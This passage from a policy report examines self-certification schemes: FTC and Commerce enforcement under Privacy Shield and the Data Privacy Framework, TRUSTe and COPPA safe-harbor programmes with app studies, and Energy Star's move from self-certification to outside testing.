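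The public list had improved only partly. A company could apply for renewal up to 30 days late and then take 45 days to finish. If it didn't finish in time, Commerce's warning letter gave it another 30 days, so it could stay on the "active" list for 105 days after its renewal date, or longer if Commerce was slow to notice. A year earlier, Commerce had assured the European Commission that the gap would last at most 45 days.

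In August 2019 an outside regulator, the data protection authority of the German state of Hessen, searched the Privacy Shield list and found about 300 companies listed as active but past their renewal date, some 30 of them since 2018. When Commerce followed up, it found that 110 had renewed and 73 were still in the process, and it removed the other 119. About 6 per cent of listed companies were overdue, compared with the 11 per cent that Connolly had found in 2008.

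### The FTC's cases

The FTC's *Privacy Shield and Safe Harbor Enforcement*, a list that accompanied a 2023 letter to the European Commission, names 26 Privacy Shield cases. The table gives the date each case was announced, except for Flo Health, where it gives the date of the final order.

| Date | Companies | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Decusoft, Tru Communication, Md7 | Never completed certification |
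| July 2018 | ReadyTech | False claim of certification |
| September 2018 | IDmission | Never completed certification |
| September 2018 | mResource | Lapsed certification |
| September 2018 | SmartStart, VenPath | Lapsed certification, no assurance about data kept |
| June 2019 | SecurTest | Never completed certification |
| July 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Lapsed certification, no assurance about data kept |
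| September 2019 | LotaData, DCR Workforce, Thru, Trueface.ai | Never completed certification |
| September 2019 | EmpiriStat | Lapsed certification, no assurance about data kept, no verification |
| September 2019 to June 2021 | RagingWire, Medable, Click Labs, Incentive Services, Global Data Vault, TDARX, T&M Protection, Ortho-Clinical Diagnostics | Unsorted |
| June 2021 | Flo Health | Violation of the principles |
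| March 2022 | CafePress | Violation of the principles |
| May 2022 | Twitter | Violation of the principles |

The FTC brought three cases in 2017, five in 2018 and seven in the first nine months of 2019. Its list gives no dates or allegations for the next eight cases. They probably concerned membership too, because the agency named only Flo, CafePress and Twitter as examples of substantive violations.

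Of the 15 cases up to September 2019, at least nine involved companies that never completed their certification, and five involved companies that let it lapse. Under Safe Harbor, most cases had involved lapses. Companies had not necessarily become better at renewing. Commerce now referred companies to the FTC from its own files of unfinished applications, and it resolved many lapses by letter before they reached the FTC.

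If membership grew steadily between reviews, companies had accumulated a combined 8,800 or so years of membership in Privacy Shield by September 2019. The FTC brought one case for every 590 of those years, almost the same as Safe Harbor's overall rate of one per 570 and well below the rate in Safe Harbor's last two years. In Privacy Shield's third year, the FTC's seven cases equalled about 1 per cent of the number of false claims Commerce found. Replacing Safe Harbor with Privacy Shield had evidently changed Commerce's work far more than the FTC's.

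Four of the five companies with lapsed certifications also faced a charge of failing to assure Commerce that they would keep protecting data collected while they were members. This counts as a substantive violation because the scheme required the assurance, but only barely, since a company could fail to send the form and still protect the data.

European officials wanted the FTC to bring cases about how companies treated data. In 2018 the FTC told them it had begun sending subpoenas to Privacy Shield members to look for substantive violations, which it could do without suspecting any particular company. A year later, all seven new cases were about membership. The European Commission had expected something "more vigourous" and saw no good reason for the FTC to withhold even anonymous information about the inquiries. The FTC replied that several investigations were taking longer because it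 was examining the full range of possible violations.

The cases about conduct came later. In its letter to the European Commission, the FTC (2023) said it had alleged that Flo, a fertility-tracking app, disclosed users' health information to analytics companies after promising to keep it private. It had also alleged that CafePress failed to secure sensitive customer information and covered up a major data breach, and that Twitter used information people gave to secure their accounts, including telephone numbers, to sell targeted advertising.

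Twitter paid a $150 million penalty for violating an earlier FTC order. The FTC's complaint also alleged that Twitter's practices, which affected more than 140 million customers, had broken the Privacy Shield principle that a company must use data only for compatible purposes. Without the earlier order, the breach of Privacy Shield would have been a first violation and brought no fine.

### EmpiriStat and the missing verification

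EmpiriStat let its Privacy Shield certification lapse but kept claiming membership in its privacy policy, even after Commerce warned it. The case went to the FTC, which alleged that the company had claimed a membership it no longer held, had not confirmed to Commerce after the lapse that it would keep protecting the data it had received as a member, and had not carried out the annual verification. In that verification, a company confirms, through its own assessment or an outside review, that it has described its privacy practices accurately and put them into effect.

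The third allegation is the most interesting for a self-certification scheme, because a company's declaration is supposed to rest on that verification. Commerce did not ask for outside proof of the verification or test for it in spot checks. A company that skipped it but renewed on time would probably have escaped notice, whereas EmpiriStat had drawn attention by letting its certification lapse.

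The FTC announced the EmpiriStat settlement on 3 September 2019, along with settlements with four companies that had applied for Privacy Shield certification but never completed it. According to PubKGroup's *FTC Settles Enforcement Actions Relating to Privacy Shield Certifications*, all five were banned from misrepresenting their participation in any privacy or security programme and had to report to the FTC on their compliance. EmpiriStat also had to apply Privacy Shield protections to the data it had collected as a member, or return or delete it. The order against TES Franchising four years earlier had no such requirement. The requirement gave some protection to the people whose data EmpiriStat held, which a ban on misrepresentation alone would not have done.

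### Schrems II

On 16 July 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Privacy Shield as well, in a second case connected with Max Schrems. The Court based both rulings on US surveillance practices that fell short of EU standards for privacy and legal redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). Privacy Shield had included a State Department ombudsperson for complaints about access by intelligence agencies, but the Court found this inadequate.

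Company conduct played no part in the ruling, so the better checks introduced in 2016 could not have saved the scheme. The FTC wrote to the European Commission in 2023 that the ruling was based on issues other than the commercial principles the agency enforced. The FTC had an interest in that reading, but WilmerHale's account agrees with it.

The FTC kept enforcing Privacy Shield promises after the ruling, because a company that still made them could deceive its customers. The final order against Flo and the cases against CafePress and Twitter all date from this period. The agency therefore took its strongest action under the scheme after companies could no longer use it as a legal basis for sending data from Europe.

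### The Data Privacy Framework

The third scheme, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, took effect in July 2023. To meet the Court's objections, an American executive order of October 2022 had placed new limits on intelligence gathering and given Europeans a new way to seek redress. Companies followed much the same procedure as before.

Membership in the Data Privacy Framework has grown more slowly than it did under Privacy Shield. More than 2,800 companies had joined by July 2024. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) put the figure at more than 3,700 in November 2026. Privacy Shield had passed 5,000 in about the same length of time. Two annulments may have discouraged companies from joining. Even in 2018, some companies had stayed out of Privacy Shield or not renewed, citing doubts about its long-term stability.

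Commerce sends reminders a month, two weeks and a day before the renewal date. If a company lapses, Commerce moves it to a public "inactive" list and asks whether it means to withdraw or renew. To renew, the company must confirm that it applied the principles during the gap.

The only periodic review so far took place in July 2024. By then Commerce had rejected 33 applications, according to the European Commission's *first periodic review of the functioning of the adequacy decision* (2024). It had monitored companies already on the list mainly through occasional searches of the web and the media. It reported no compliance problems and had referred no companies to the FTC. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, praised the work on certification in its own review that November, according to Hunton's summary, *EDPB Adopts First Report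 Under Data Privacy Framework*.

The Department of Commerce probably found no problems that year because it had hardly looked. Its spot checks in 2018 and 2019 had found possible defects at a fifth or more of the companies it examined. Companies' policies may have been in better order under the new scheme, since Commerce had only recently reviewed many of the members, but that is the less likely explanation. Commerce told the European Commission that it was developing automated tools to check more systematically.

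Complaints revealed little more. BBB National Programs, a private complaints body, received 87 complaints from Europeans but could accept only two. VeraSafe, another such body, could accept six of 26. The European regulators' complaints panel had received none, and nobody had used the arbitration mechanism, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)451* (2024). Commission officials suspected that people did not always know their rights.

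### No cases over false participation

The FTC had taken no enforcement decision under the new framework by October 2024, although it was investigating several certified companies. It appears to have brought no action over false claims of participation by late November 2026. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at Commerce, defended the FTC's role that month. Duball reported that he cited existing consent orders and the agency's letters of commitment as evidence of continuity, but did not report him citing a new case.

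The FTC had said in its 2023 letter that it would change course. It expected to concentrate on substantive violations like those alleged against Twitter, CafePress and Flo, and wrote that Commerce would handle problems with participation claims. This is a sensible use of a small agency's time if Commerce searches for false claims and refers companies that ignore its letters to the FTC. Commerce made no referrals in the first year, so each agency could assume the problem was being handled while no company faced a case.

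Greenstein offered another explanation, that a complaint has to go through the company, the independent complaints body and arbitration before it reaches the FTC, so only serious misconduct is likely to get that far. That may explain why individual complaints produce few cases, but not the lack of cases over membership. Under Privacy Shield, membership cases came largely from Commerce's own checks, which did not require a European to complain first.

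The FTC's priorities have also changed. Andrew Ferguson replaced Lina Khan as chairman in 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*, the agency's leaders under him stressed a preference for established legal theories, such as those under the children's privacy statute. This change can explain only part of the shortage of cases, because the shortage began under Khan and false claims of certification are about as well established a basis for a section 5 case as any.

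Review before listing and quicker removal should have made false claims less common, but companies are unlikely to have stopped making them. Under a scheme with almost the same rules, Commerce found 669 false claims in less than a year once it began searching every quarter. Of the five complaints mentioning the new framework that the FTC had received by 2024, two concerned companies on the inactive list and two concerned companies that did not participate. The division of labour between the agencies, together with Commerce's light monitoring, best explains the missing cases. Commerce may since have corrected many false claims by letter, which would leave no public trace.

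European pressure has also become less frequent. Privacy Shield's rules tightened after each annual review, but the next review of the Data Privacy Framework is due three years after the 2024 report, according to JD Supra.

### Latombe and the independence of the FTC

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the European Commission's decision approving the framework. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court, the American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance, is not independent, and that US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. On 31 October he appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union, asking it to set the judgment aside and annul the decision. The appeal was still pending in November 2026. Like both Schrems cases, it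 is about the American government rather than the companies.

A newer dispute concerns the supervision of companies. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, without cause. The European Commission had approved the framework partly on the understanding that a president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 31 July, the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to examine whether the ruling had undermined the framework's legal foundation, according to PPC Land's *EDPB puts EU-US data pact in doubt* (2026). Schrems's campaign group, noyb, had already concluded that it had, in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*.

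At a November conference of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Greenstein said he saw no practical effect because the FTC could still enforce companies' promises, Duball reported. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission largely shared his confidence but said the matter was under "ongoing assessment" and chiefly affected the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Schrems was drafting a complaint based on the ruling but had not yet filed it. If he files it, European judges may have to consider how independent the agency that polices self-certified companies must be, a question that neither of his earlier victories depended on.

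## Privacy seals and children's privacy programmes

If a regulator cannot check what companies do with personal data, a private certifier paid by those companies might do it instead. TRUSTe was the best-known privacy certifier in the United States, and TES Franchising had falsely claimed to hold its licence. The FTC and New York State both took action against TRUSTe over its checks, and a Harvard researcher compared the websites it approved with the rest of the web.

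### How the TRUSTe seal worked

TRUSTe began in California in 1997 as a non-profit. It supplied privacy seals to companies that met its published requirements, such as disclosing how they used personal information and giving people some choice about it. It checked companies' compliance through interviews, documents, scanning software and manual tests, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc., Complaint* (2015). The seal linked to a page on TRUSTe's website that confirmed who held it and how long it was valid, so the few visitors who clicked could easily spot an expired seal. From 2002 TRUSTe also offered a seal to companies certifying themselves under the US–EU Safe Harbor.

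TRUSTe charged companies up to $7,999 a year and earned a fee only if it certified their sites. Esther Dyson, one of its founders, later called TRUSTe "a little too corporate". It became a for-profit company in July 2008.

### The skipped reviews

TRUSTe's published rules required every seal holder to be recertified each year, to catch changes in its privacy policy or business. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe skipped this annual review in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe kept renewing clients whose privacy policies described TRUSTe as a non-profit, using wording TRUSTe had supplied. Some of those descriptions stayed online until autumn 2013, five years after TRUSTe had stopped being a non-profit.

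TRUSTe (2014) replied that the missed reviews were less than 10 per cent of those due and involved only clients on multi-year agreements. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, added that over 90 per cent of these clients had two-year contracts, so most had a review every other year, according to PL&B's *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014). The figures are plausible, since they imply more than 1,400 reviews due each year and TRUSTe had about 1,550 certified sites in early 2006. But they mean that TRUSTe skipped reviews in years when a client's contract was not up for renewal. The FTC did not allege that any of the unreviewed companies had misused data.

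In March 2015 the FTC (2015) voted 5-0 to approve the final settlement. TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. The payment was legally a surrender of gains rather than a fine. Under the FTC's *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc., Decision and Order* (2015), TRUSTe may not misrepresent how or how often it reviews companies, or how independent it is. The order runs until at least March 2035.

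The order does not itself require an annual review, so for most of its seals TRUSTe could have complied by promising less. Its children's programme was the exception, because federal rules already required a yearly assessment. For that programme, the order also required ten years of sworn reports on how TRUSTe assessed its members. Two advocacy groups, CDD and CCFC, had asked the FTC for stronger terms but did not get them.

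### Edelman's study of seal holders

A certifier that skips some reviews may still pick good companies in the first place. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether TRUSTe did. He checked which of about half a million of the most popular websites, as ranked by a large American internet provider, held a seal from TRUSTe or its smaller rival BBBOnLine.

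Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave a different email address to each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered, then scanned for spyware. It also checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

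| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a user's trust only if good sites are more likely than bad ones to hold it:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For TRUSTe, the two probabilities were about 0.17 and 0.38 per cent, so the inequality was reversed. A user who saw the seal and knew these figures should have become more suspicious of the site.

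Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, a term from insurance economics, where the people keenest to buy cover are often those most likely to claim. A famous shop gains little from a privacy seal because customers already trust it, but a site that sells its users' email addresses may gain a lot. If the checks are easy to pass, untrustworthy sites will apply in disproportionate numbers. This can last only while enough users fail to notice, because sites won't pay for a seal that nobody believes. TRUSTe had started with reputable companies that hoped to avoid regulation, and Edelman thought their good name had benefited the less reputable sites that joined later.

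Older membership lists fit this account. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.2 per cent of 319 sites a year later and 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. The last figure is lower than the 5.4 per cent in the main comparison, probably because that comparison included only popular sites. But Edelman had no record of how the early members behaved at the time and judged them by their later conduct, so the trend is better evidence of which sites joined and stayed than of how the sites changed.

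SiteAdvisor also tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. TRUSTe set no limit on how much email a site could send and, for its website seal, did not restrict the software a site offered, so a company could keep every promise in its privacy policy and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The 50 bad sites are therefore evidence of a low standard, not of 50 substantive violations. Sites with seals also tended to be more complex than others and so had more ways to fail. When Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, TRUSTe's members still did worse, though by a smaller margin.

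A single comparison also cannot separate adverse selection from the possibility that companies grew careless once they had the seal, or show whether certification improved the sites that sought it. TRUSTe (2006), responding to an early version of the study, wrote that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. If so, a bad site might have improved and still been worse than average. But the figures are TRUSTe's own, and they would count a reworded policy the same as an end to spying on users.

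TRUSTe was less convincing about what happened after certification. Edelman counted 3,416 user complaints since January 2003, and TRUSTe had concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe pointed to its public expulsion of Gratis Internet, but it had cleared the company in a 2004 investigation. New York, which sued Gratis after the expulsion, found that it had sold the details of 7.2 million users in breach of its privacy policy. Of the four untrustworthy members that Edelman named, TRUSTe said that two had left, one had appeared on its list by mistake and one was still certified. Carolyn Hodge, defending the programme on TRUSTe's blog, wrote that some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman had pointed them out.

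BBBOnLine did better, and Edelman attributed this to its closer examination of applicants, who first had to join a local Better Business Bureau. But it had only three bad sites, so its advantage could be due to chance, and the advantage disappeared among sites with forms or downloads. The examination was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it stopped taking applications, apparently because too few sites wanted to take part.

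### Approved programmes under COPPA

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It also lets the FTC approve private "safe harbor" programmes, which are unrelated to the US–EU scheme. Each programme's guidelines must protect children about as well as the FTC's own rule does, or better. The programme must assess its members every year and discipline those that break the guidelines.

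A member that follows the guidelines counts as complying with most of the COPPA rule. The FTC also considers a company's record in the programme before it investigates or sues, so a careless certifier can mislead the regulator as well as parents. This protection is worth paying for because a first breach of COPPA can bring a fine, unlike a first plain breach of section 5. kidSAFE, one of the approved programmes, advertises that it "helps shield" certified products from "the threat of FTC fines and enforcement".

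TRUSTe ran one of these programmes too. New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, investigated two of its former clients, the toy maker Hasbro and the gaming site Roblox, and found illegal third-party trackers on their websites, according to IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program*. He then alleged that TRUSTe had left most or all of the children's pages out of its tracker scans of clients' sites, had not given clients the relevant results, and had accepted clients' word that the trackers it did find were lawful, according to the InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017).

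The last allegation is the most damaging to the idea of outside certification, because the client was in effect certifying itself and paying TRUSTe to sign off. TRUSTe settled in April 2017 for $100,000 and agreed to scan a substantial portion of its clients' sites. It told ABC News that it had fixed the problem, according to WEIS Radio's *NY AG announces child online privacy settlement*. It was still one of seven federally approved programmes in March 2018.

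### Certified and uncertified apps

Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, made the most direct comparison of certified and uncertified products. They tested 5,855 popular free Android apps from the family section of Google's app store. Developers had to agree that their apps complied with COPPA to be listed in that section, so the comparison is largely between apps that an outside body had certified and apps that only their developers had vouched for.

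Each app ran for ten minutes on a modified phone while software tapped and swiped at random. The phone recorded what personal data the app accessed and where it sent it. No parent took part, so any app that sent a child's location during the test did so without a parent's consent. The researchers then searched the web for apps certified by the seven programmes and found 237.

| Certifier | Apps tested | Sent location or contact data without consent |
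|---|---:|---:|
| TRUSTe | 24 | 10 (42%) |
| PRIVO | 57 | 7 (12%) |
| kidSAFE | 42 | 4 (10%) |
| iKeepSafe | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| ESRB | 43 | 1 (2%) |
| CARU | 66 | 1 (2%) |
| Aristotle | 1 | 0 |
| All certified apps | 237 | 24 (10%) |
| Full set of children's apps | 5,855 | about 5% |

Certified apps did this twice as often as children's apps in general. They were also more likely to send identifying codes to advertising and analytics companies whose terms banned their use in children's apps (33 per cent compared with 19 per cent).

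TRUSTe accounts for much of the gap. Without its 24 apps, the certified rate falls to 6.6 per cent, and chance could explain the remaining difference from the general rate. The 24 apps came from only seven companies, so one developer's habits could have affected several results. The researchers also had to identify certified apps from seals, privacy policies and web searches, because only kidSAFE and CARU published lists of what they had certified. They described their findings as potential violations, since COPPA has exemptions that software cannot assess. Random tapping also misses parts of an app, so the counts are minimums for both certified and uncertified apps. On this evidence, certification did not make apps safer on average, but the claim that it made them worse depends heavily on TRUSTe's apps.

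### Aristotle's removal

The FTC removed a programme for the first time in 2021, two decades after the COPPA rule took effect. The programme was run by Aristotle International, which the FTC had approved in 2012. Early in 2021 the FTC warned Aristotle that the company might not be monitoring its members sufficiently, and it found Aristotle's response inadequate. After FTC staff said they would recommend revoking its approval, Aristotle withdrew on 1 June. The FTC announced the removal in August. Aristotle's members lost their favourable treatment, but the agency announced no fine for Aristotle and did not say whether any member had broken the law.

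Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, saw "a clear conflict of interest" when companies fund the organisations that police them. PRIVO, a rival programme, welcomed the removal and argued that only certifiers with strict standards should survive. The threat of losing approval is probably a stronger deterrent than TRUSTe's two payments, since a COPPA programme that loses approval has little left to sell. But only one programme has been removed in twenty years, so the threat is remote.

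### What the 2025 rule discloses

The FTC tightened its oversight of the programmes in the Federal Register's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). Every programme had to publish a list of its members and each website or service it had certified by 21 July 2025, and must update the list every six months. The list must show when a certificate covers a game on one operating system but not on another. Researchers repeating the app study could now sample randomly from complete lists instead of searching for seals.

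Each programme reports other information only to the FTC. Its annual report must name members that have left, describe each disciplinary action and how the programme decides on discipline, and summarise the results of the yearly assessments. The report must include copies of any complaints the programme has received about violations of its guidelines, and state whether it sells members other services, such as training. Every three years, starting by April 2028, each programme must also explain the technology it uses to assess members.

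One commenter asked the FTC to make the individual assessments public so that parents could compare programmes. The agency refused because the assessments might contain confidential business information and because publicity might discourage certifiers from recording problems. The FTC also asked for views on conflicts of interest and decided that no new rule was needed. CARU told the agency that members had to pay only for the review. The ESRB, which also rates video games, denied that a conflict was inherent and cited the FTC's "robust" oversight. The FTC did not change how certifiers are paid, although a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, had already found that changing how auditors are chosen and paid could make their reports more accurate.

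### The case for the certifiers

Certifiers argue that the public never sees their most useful work. For example, a reviewer might notice a tracker in a children's game and have the developer remove it before any parent has reason to complain. The ESRB told the FTC that many failures are technical, inadvertent and quickly fixed, and that having to disclose every correction would discourage companies from joining. The FTC largely agreed, and a programme need not describe a problem in its annual report if the member fixes it promptly and is not formally disciplined.

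The argument is reasonable but incomplete. When the Department of Commerce spot-checked Privacy Shield members, nearly all of those with defects corrected them on request, and there is no obvious reason a paid reviewer would get a worse response. ESRB's public list, *Kids Seal Certified Products*, describes an initial assessment of each product followed by two reviews a year, more than the rule requires. But a certifier that finds and fixes many problems and one that never looks can both report no disciplinary action. The assessment summaries may help the FTC tell them apart, but parents still have to trust the certifier.

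The best independent evidence in the certifiers' favour comes from the 2018 app study. Of the 109 apps certified by CARU or the ESRB, 2 sent location or contact data without consent, less than half the general rate. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance, and careful developers may have chosen those two programmes.

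## Energy Star labels and CE-marked goods

Physical products are a better test of self-certification than privacy because any competent laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, while few people can tell what an app does with a child's location. Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient products, is especially useful because it switched from self-certification to outside testing, and laboratory results exist from both periods.

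The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the Energy Star label in 1992 for computers and monitors, and the Department of Energy (DOE) joined the programme in 1996. By 2009 more than 2,400 manufacturers had qualified over 40,000 models, most of them 10 to 25 per cent more efficient than federal law required. The label was worth money because federal agencies had to buy labelled or similarly efficient products, and the government had set aside nearly $300 million for rebates to households that bought labelled appliances.

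### The petrol-powered alarm clock

Before 2011, a manufacturer signed a partnership agreement and received a password to download the Energy Star logos. It then submitted a form or online entry for each product, stating its energy use and certifying that it met the specification. A few categories, including compact fluorescent bulbs but not refrigerators, also required test results from an independent laboratory. Officials relied largely on manufacturers to report one another's violations.

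The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested this procedure undercover from June 2009. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that investigators invented four manufacturing firms and gave them websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The programme did not telephone the firms or visit their addresses, and it admitted two of them without first looking at their websites. The firms could download the product label before they had an approved product.

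The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two, and had not ruled on the other three when the investigation ended. The results depended heavily on whether the product category required an outside check.

| | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No outside check required (16 products) | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Outside check required (4 products) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

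The most famous approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock, which was 18 inches high and had the model name "Black Gold". An automated system handled the application and alerted a human reviewer only to unusual figures. The clock's energy figures were plausible, so EPA officials thought that probably nobody had read its description.

Human reviewers did not ask for much more. They approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. When a dehumidifier appeared to be 20 per cent more efficient than the best one on the list, they asked the firm to confirm the figure and accepted its e-mail. They did not question a heat pump with a similar advantage. The firm's website showed its room air cleaner as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The product needed a file number from Underwriters Laboratories, a safety-testing company, but the investigators left the space blank,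 assured officials by e-mail that the product met the standard, and got approval. Officials did catch a ventilating fan, because they checked with the trade body that was supposed to have tested it.

The application forms warned that lying to the government was a crime, but they cited the wrong title of the US Code. Real companies found one of the invented firms on the Energy Star website and asked to place large recurring orders for its power adapters.

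GAO had designed its products to meet the efficiency thresholds on paper, so a reviewer who looked only at the numbers had no reason to reject them. GAO did not test the checks made after a product went on sale. The 15 approvals are also weak evidence of how many real manufacturers were cheating.

A DOE pilot programme from the same year gives a better idea of that. DOE (2012) selected 239 labelled models, including refrigerators, washing machines and room air conditioners, and had independent laboratories test one unit of each. If a unit was more than 5 per cent worse than the specification, the laboratories could test up to seven more units of that model. The first round flagged 44 models (18 per cent). Twelve of these passed the second round, and DOE referred 24 (10 per cent of all those selected) to the EPA. It did not test the other eight further, and some of them were no longer on sale.

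Most appliances that carried the label met its standard, even though almost any product could get it. Competitors may be part of the reason, because some manufacturers bought rivals' refrigerators and measured their electricity use. After competitors complained about LG Electronics, DOE ordered the company to remove the label from some of its refrigerators by January 2010, though LG disputed the test methods in court. Privacy schemes have no equivalent check, because a company cannot buy a rival's customer database and inspect it.

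### Outside testing from 2011

The EPA already had plans for more testing when GAO briefed it, and in 2011 it ended self-certification for the whole programme. A manufacturer must now have each model tested in a laboratory that the EPA recognises, and a separate certification body reviews the results before the product can carry the label. EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products* reports more than 20 certifiers and over 500 laboratories. EPA's *Certifying Products* says the manufacturer may still test in its own laboratory if a certifier witnesses or supervises the work.

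The certifiers also test models already on the market every year. EPA's *2024 ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category* (2023) requires them to test at least 10 per cent of the models in many categories. The EPA can nominate up to half of these, typically because of past failures or complaints, and the certifiers choose the rest at random. A model in one of these categories therefore has at least a one-in-twenty chance of random selection each year. Privacy Shield members had roughly the same chance of a spot check, but failing an Energy Star test has more serious consequences. The EPA withdraws the label, publishes the model's name, and requires the company to explain how it will stop selling the product as certified.

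Manufacturers pay for all this testing, just as companies paid TRUSTe for its seals. The conflict of interest is less serious here because another laboratory can repeat the measurements and the certifier does not control the whole sample. DOE also runs a smaller, publicly funded testing programme that targets products it has reason to doubt.

Certifiers tested 1,218 models in 2023 and the EPA disqualified 74, a compliance rate of 94 per cent, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024). Snips News' *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013) suggests a similar rate in 2012, about 93 per cent. It reports that a heating and cooling trade group put its own members' rate at 97.2 per cent, four points above the average.

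Lighting accounted for 45 of the 74 disqualifications. Just under 3 per cent of the 1,086 other models were disqualified. These figures are approximate because some of the models disqualified in 2023 had failed tests in an earlier year. The failure rate is also probably higher than it would be in a random sample, because the sample included nominated models.

It is tempting to set the 6 per cent for 2023 against the 10 per cent in DOE's pilot and credit outside certification with the difference. But the 2023 tests covered many products that the pilot left out, such as computers and windows, under different rules. Products that appear in both sets make a somewhat fairer comparison:

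| | 2010 pilot: referred to the EPA | 2023: disqualified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Room air conditioners | 13 of 77 | 0 of 20 |
| Household refrigerators and freezers | 8 of 94 | at most 5 of 120 |
| Washing machines | 2 of 39 | 1 of 19 |

Air conditioners clearly improved. If the old failure rate had persisted, a sample of 20 would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of containing no failures. Refrigerators probably improved too, while washing machines show no change. The specifications may also have changed between the two dates, and a referral in 2010 was not yet a disqualification.

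### Certified bulbs that failed anyway

The results for LED bulbs show the limits of testing a product before it goes on sale. An outside body had certified every labelled bulb, but the EPA disqualified 211 (14 per cent) of the 1,498 that certifiers retested between 2015 and 2020, according to the EPA's *LED Lamps Original Equipment Manufacturer Performance Assessment* (2022). A manufacturer can send a good sample to the laboratory and later use cheaper parts, or it can have poor quality control. A bulb's lifetime is also hard to test because the full test takes 6,000 hours, or about nine months.

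A few manufacturers accounted for many of the failures. Of the 53 manufacturers that had at least five bulbs tested, 14 had no failures, while the worst failed on six out of nine. One large manufacturer failed on 37 out of 100, which was more than a sixth of all disqualifications. Factories often sell the same bulb to several brands, so a shopper could avoid one bad brand and buy the identical bulb under another name. The EPA's report would not have helped the shopper much, since it names the manufacturers that won awards for perfect records but identifies the others only by code letters.

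The EPA responded by watching the worst manufacturers more closely. It had begun in 2013 with compact fluorescent bulbs, nominating more models for testing from factories with above-average failure rates and demanding extra quality controls from the brands they supplied. The failure rate for those bulbs fell by a third in three years, and four of the five worst manufacturers certified no bulbs to the next specification. For LED bulbs, the annual failure rate fell from 18 per cent in 2017 to 11 per cent in 2020. In 2021 the EPA halved the share of LED bulbs to be tested, citing better quality and the cost of testing relative to the price of a bulb.

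Certification before sale and yearly retesting both began with the 2011 reform, so the overall figures cannot show which helped more. The bulb results suggest that retesting matters a great deal. About one in seven of the bulbs tested had been certified but still failed, and results improved when the EPA used the retests to identify the factories responsible.

### What the change cost

Manufacturers complained about the new system. Douglas Johnson of the Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics companies, told Congress that outside certification was "significantly more expensive and time-consuming" than self-certification, particularly for small firms, but he gave no figures (Johnson 2017, *Written Statement of Douglas K. Johnson*). He argued that electronics companies had a uniformly good record and should be able to earn an exemption from certification before sale.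 A company that broke the rules would lose the exemption, and products already on the market would still be tested.

Later test results give some support to the proposal to exempt electronics from outside certification. In 2023 certifiers tested 279 models of electronics and office equipment, and the EPA disqualified six, or about 2 per cent. But all 279 had already been through outside certification, so the low rate may be a reason to keep the requirement. Congress did not adopt the exemption, and electronics still need a certifier.

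Certification fees vary by product and certifier, and the EPA does not publish a total. PolicyRisk's *EPA Renews ENERGY STAR Labeling Data Collection*, which summarises the agency's estimates, puts the paperwork alone at about $3 million a year for all participants. Five trade groups, including Johnson's, told the agency in 2025 that the reporting was reasonable and not overly burdensome, though they were not discussing laboratory fees. By then the programme had about 1,500 manufacturers and over 45,000 models, according to the EPA. That is more models than in 2009 but far fewer manufacturers. If the two counts are comparable, the cost may have driven some small firms out, although mergers and tougher specifications could also explain the drop.

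### Energy Star in 2026

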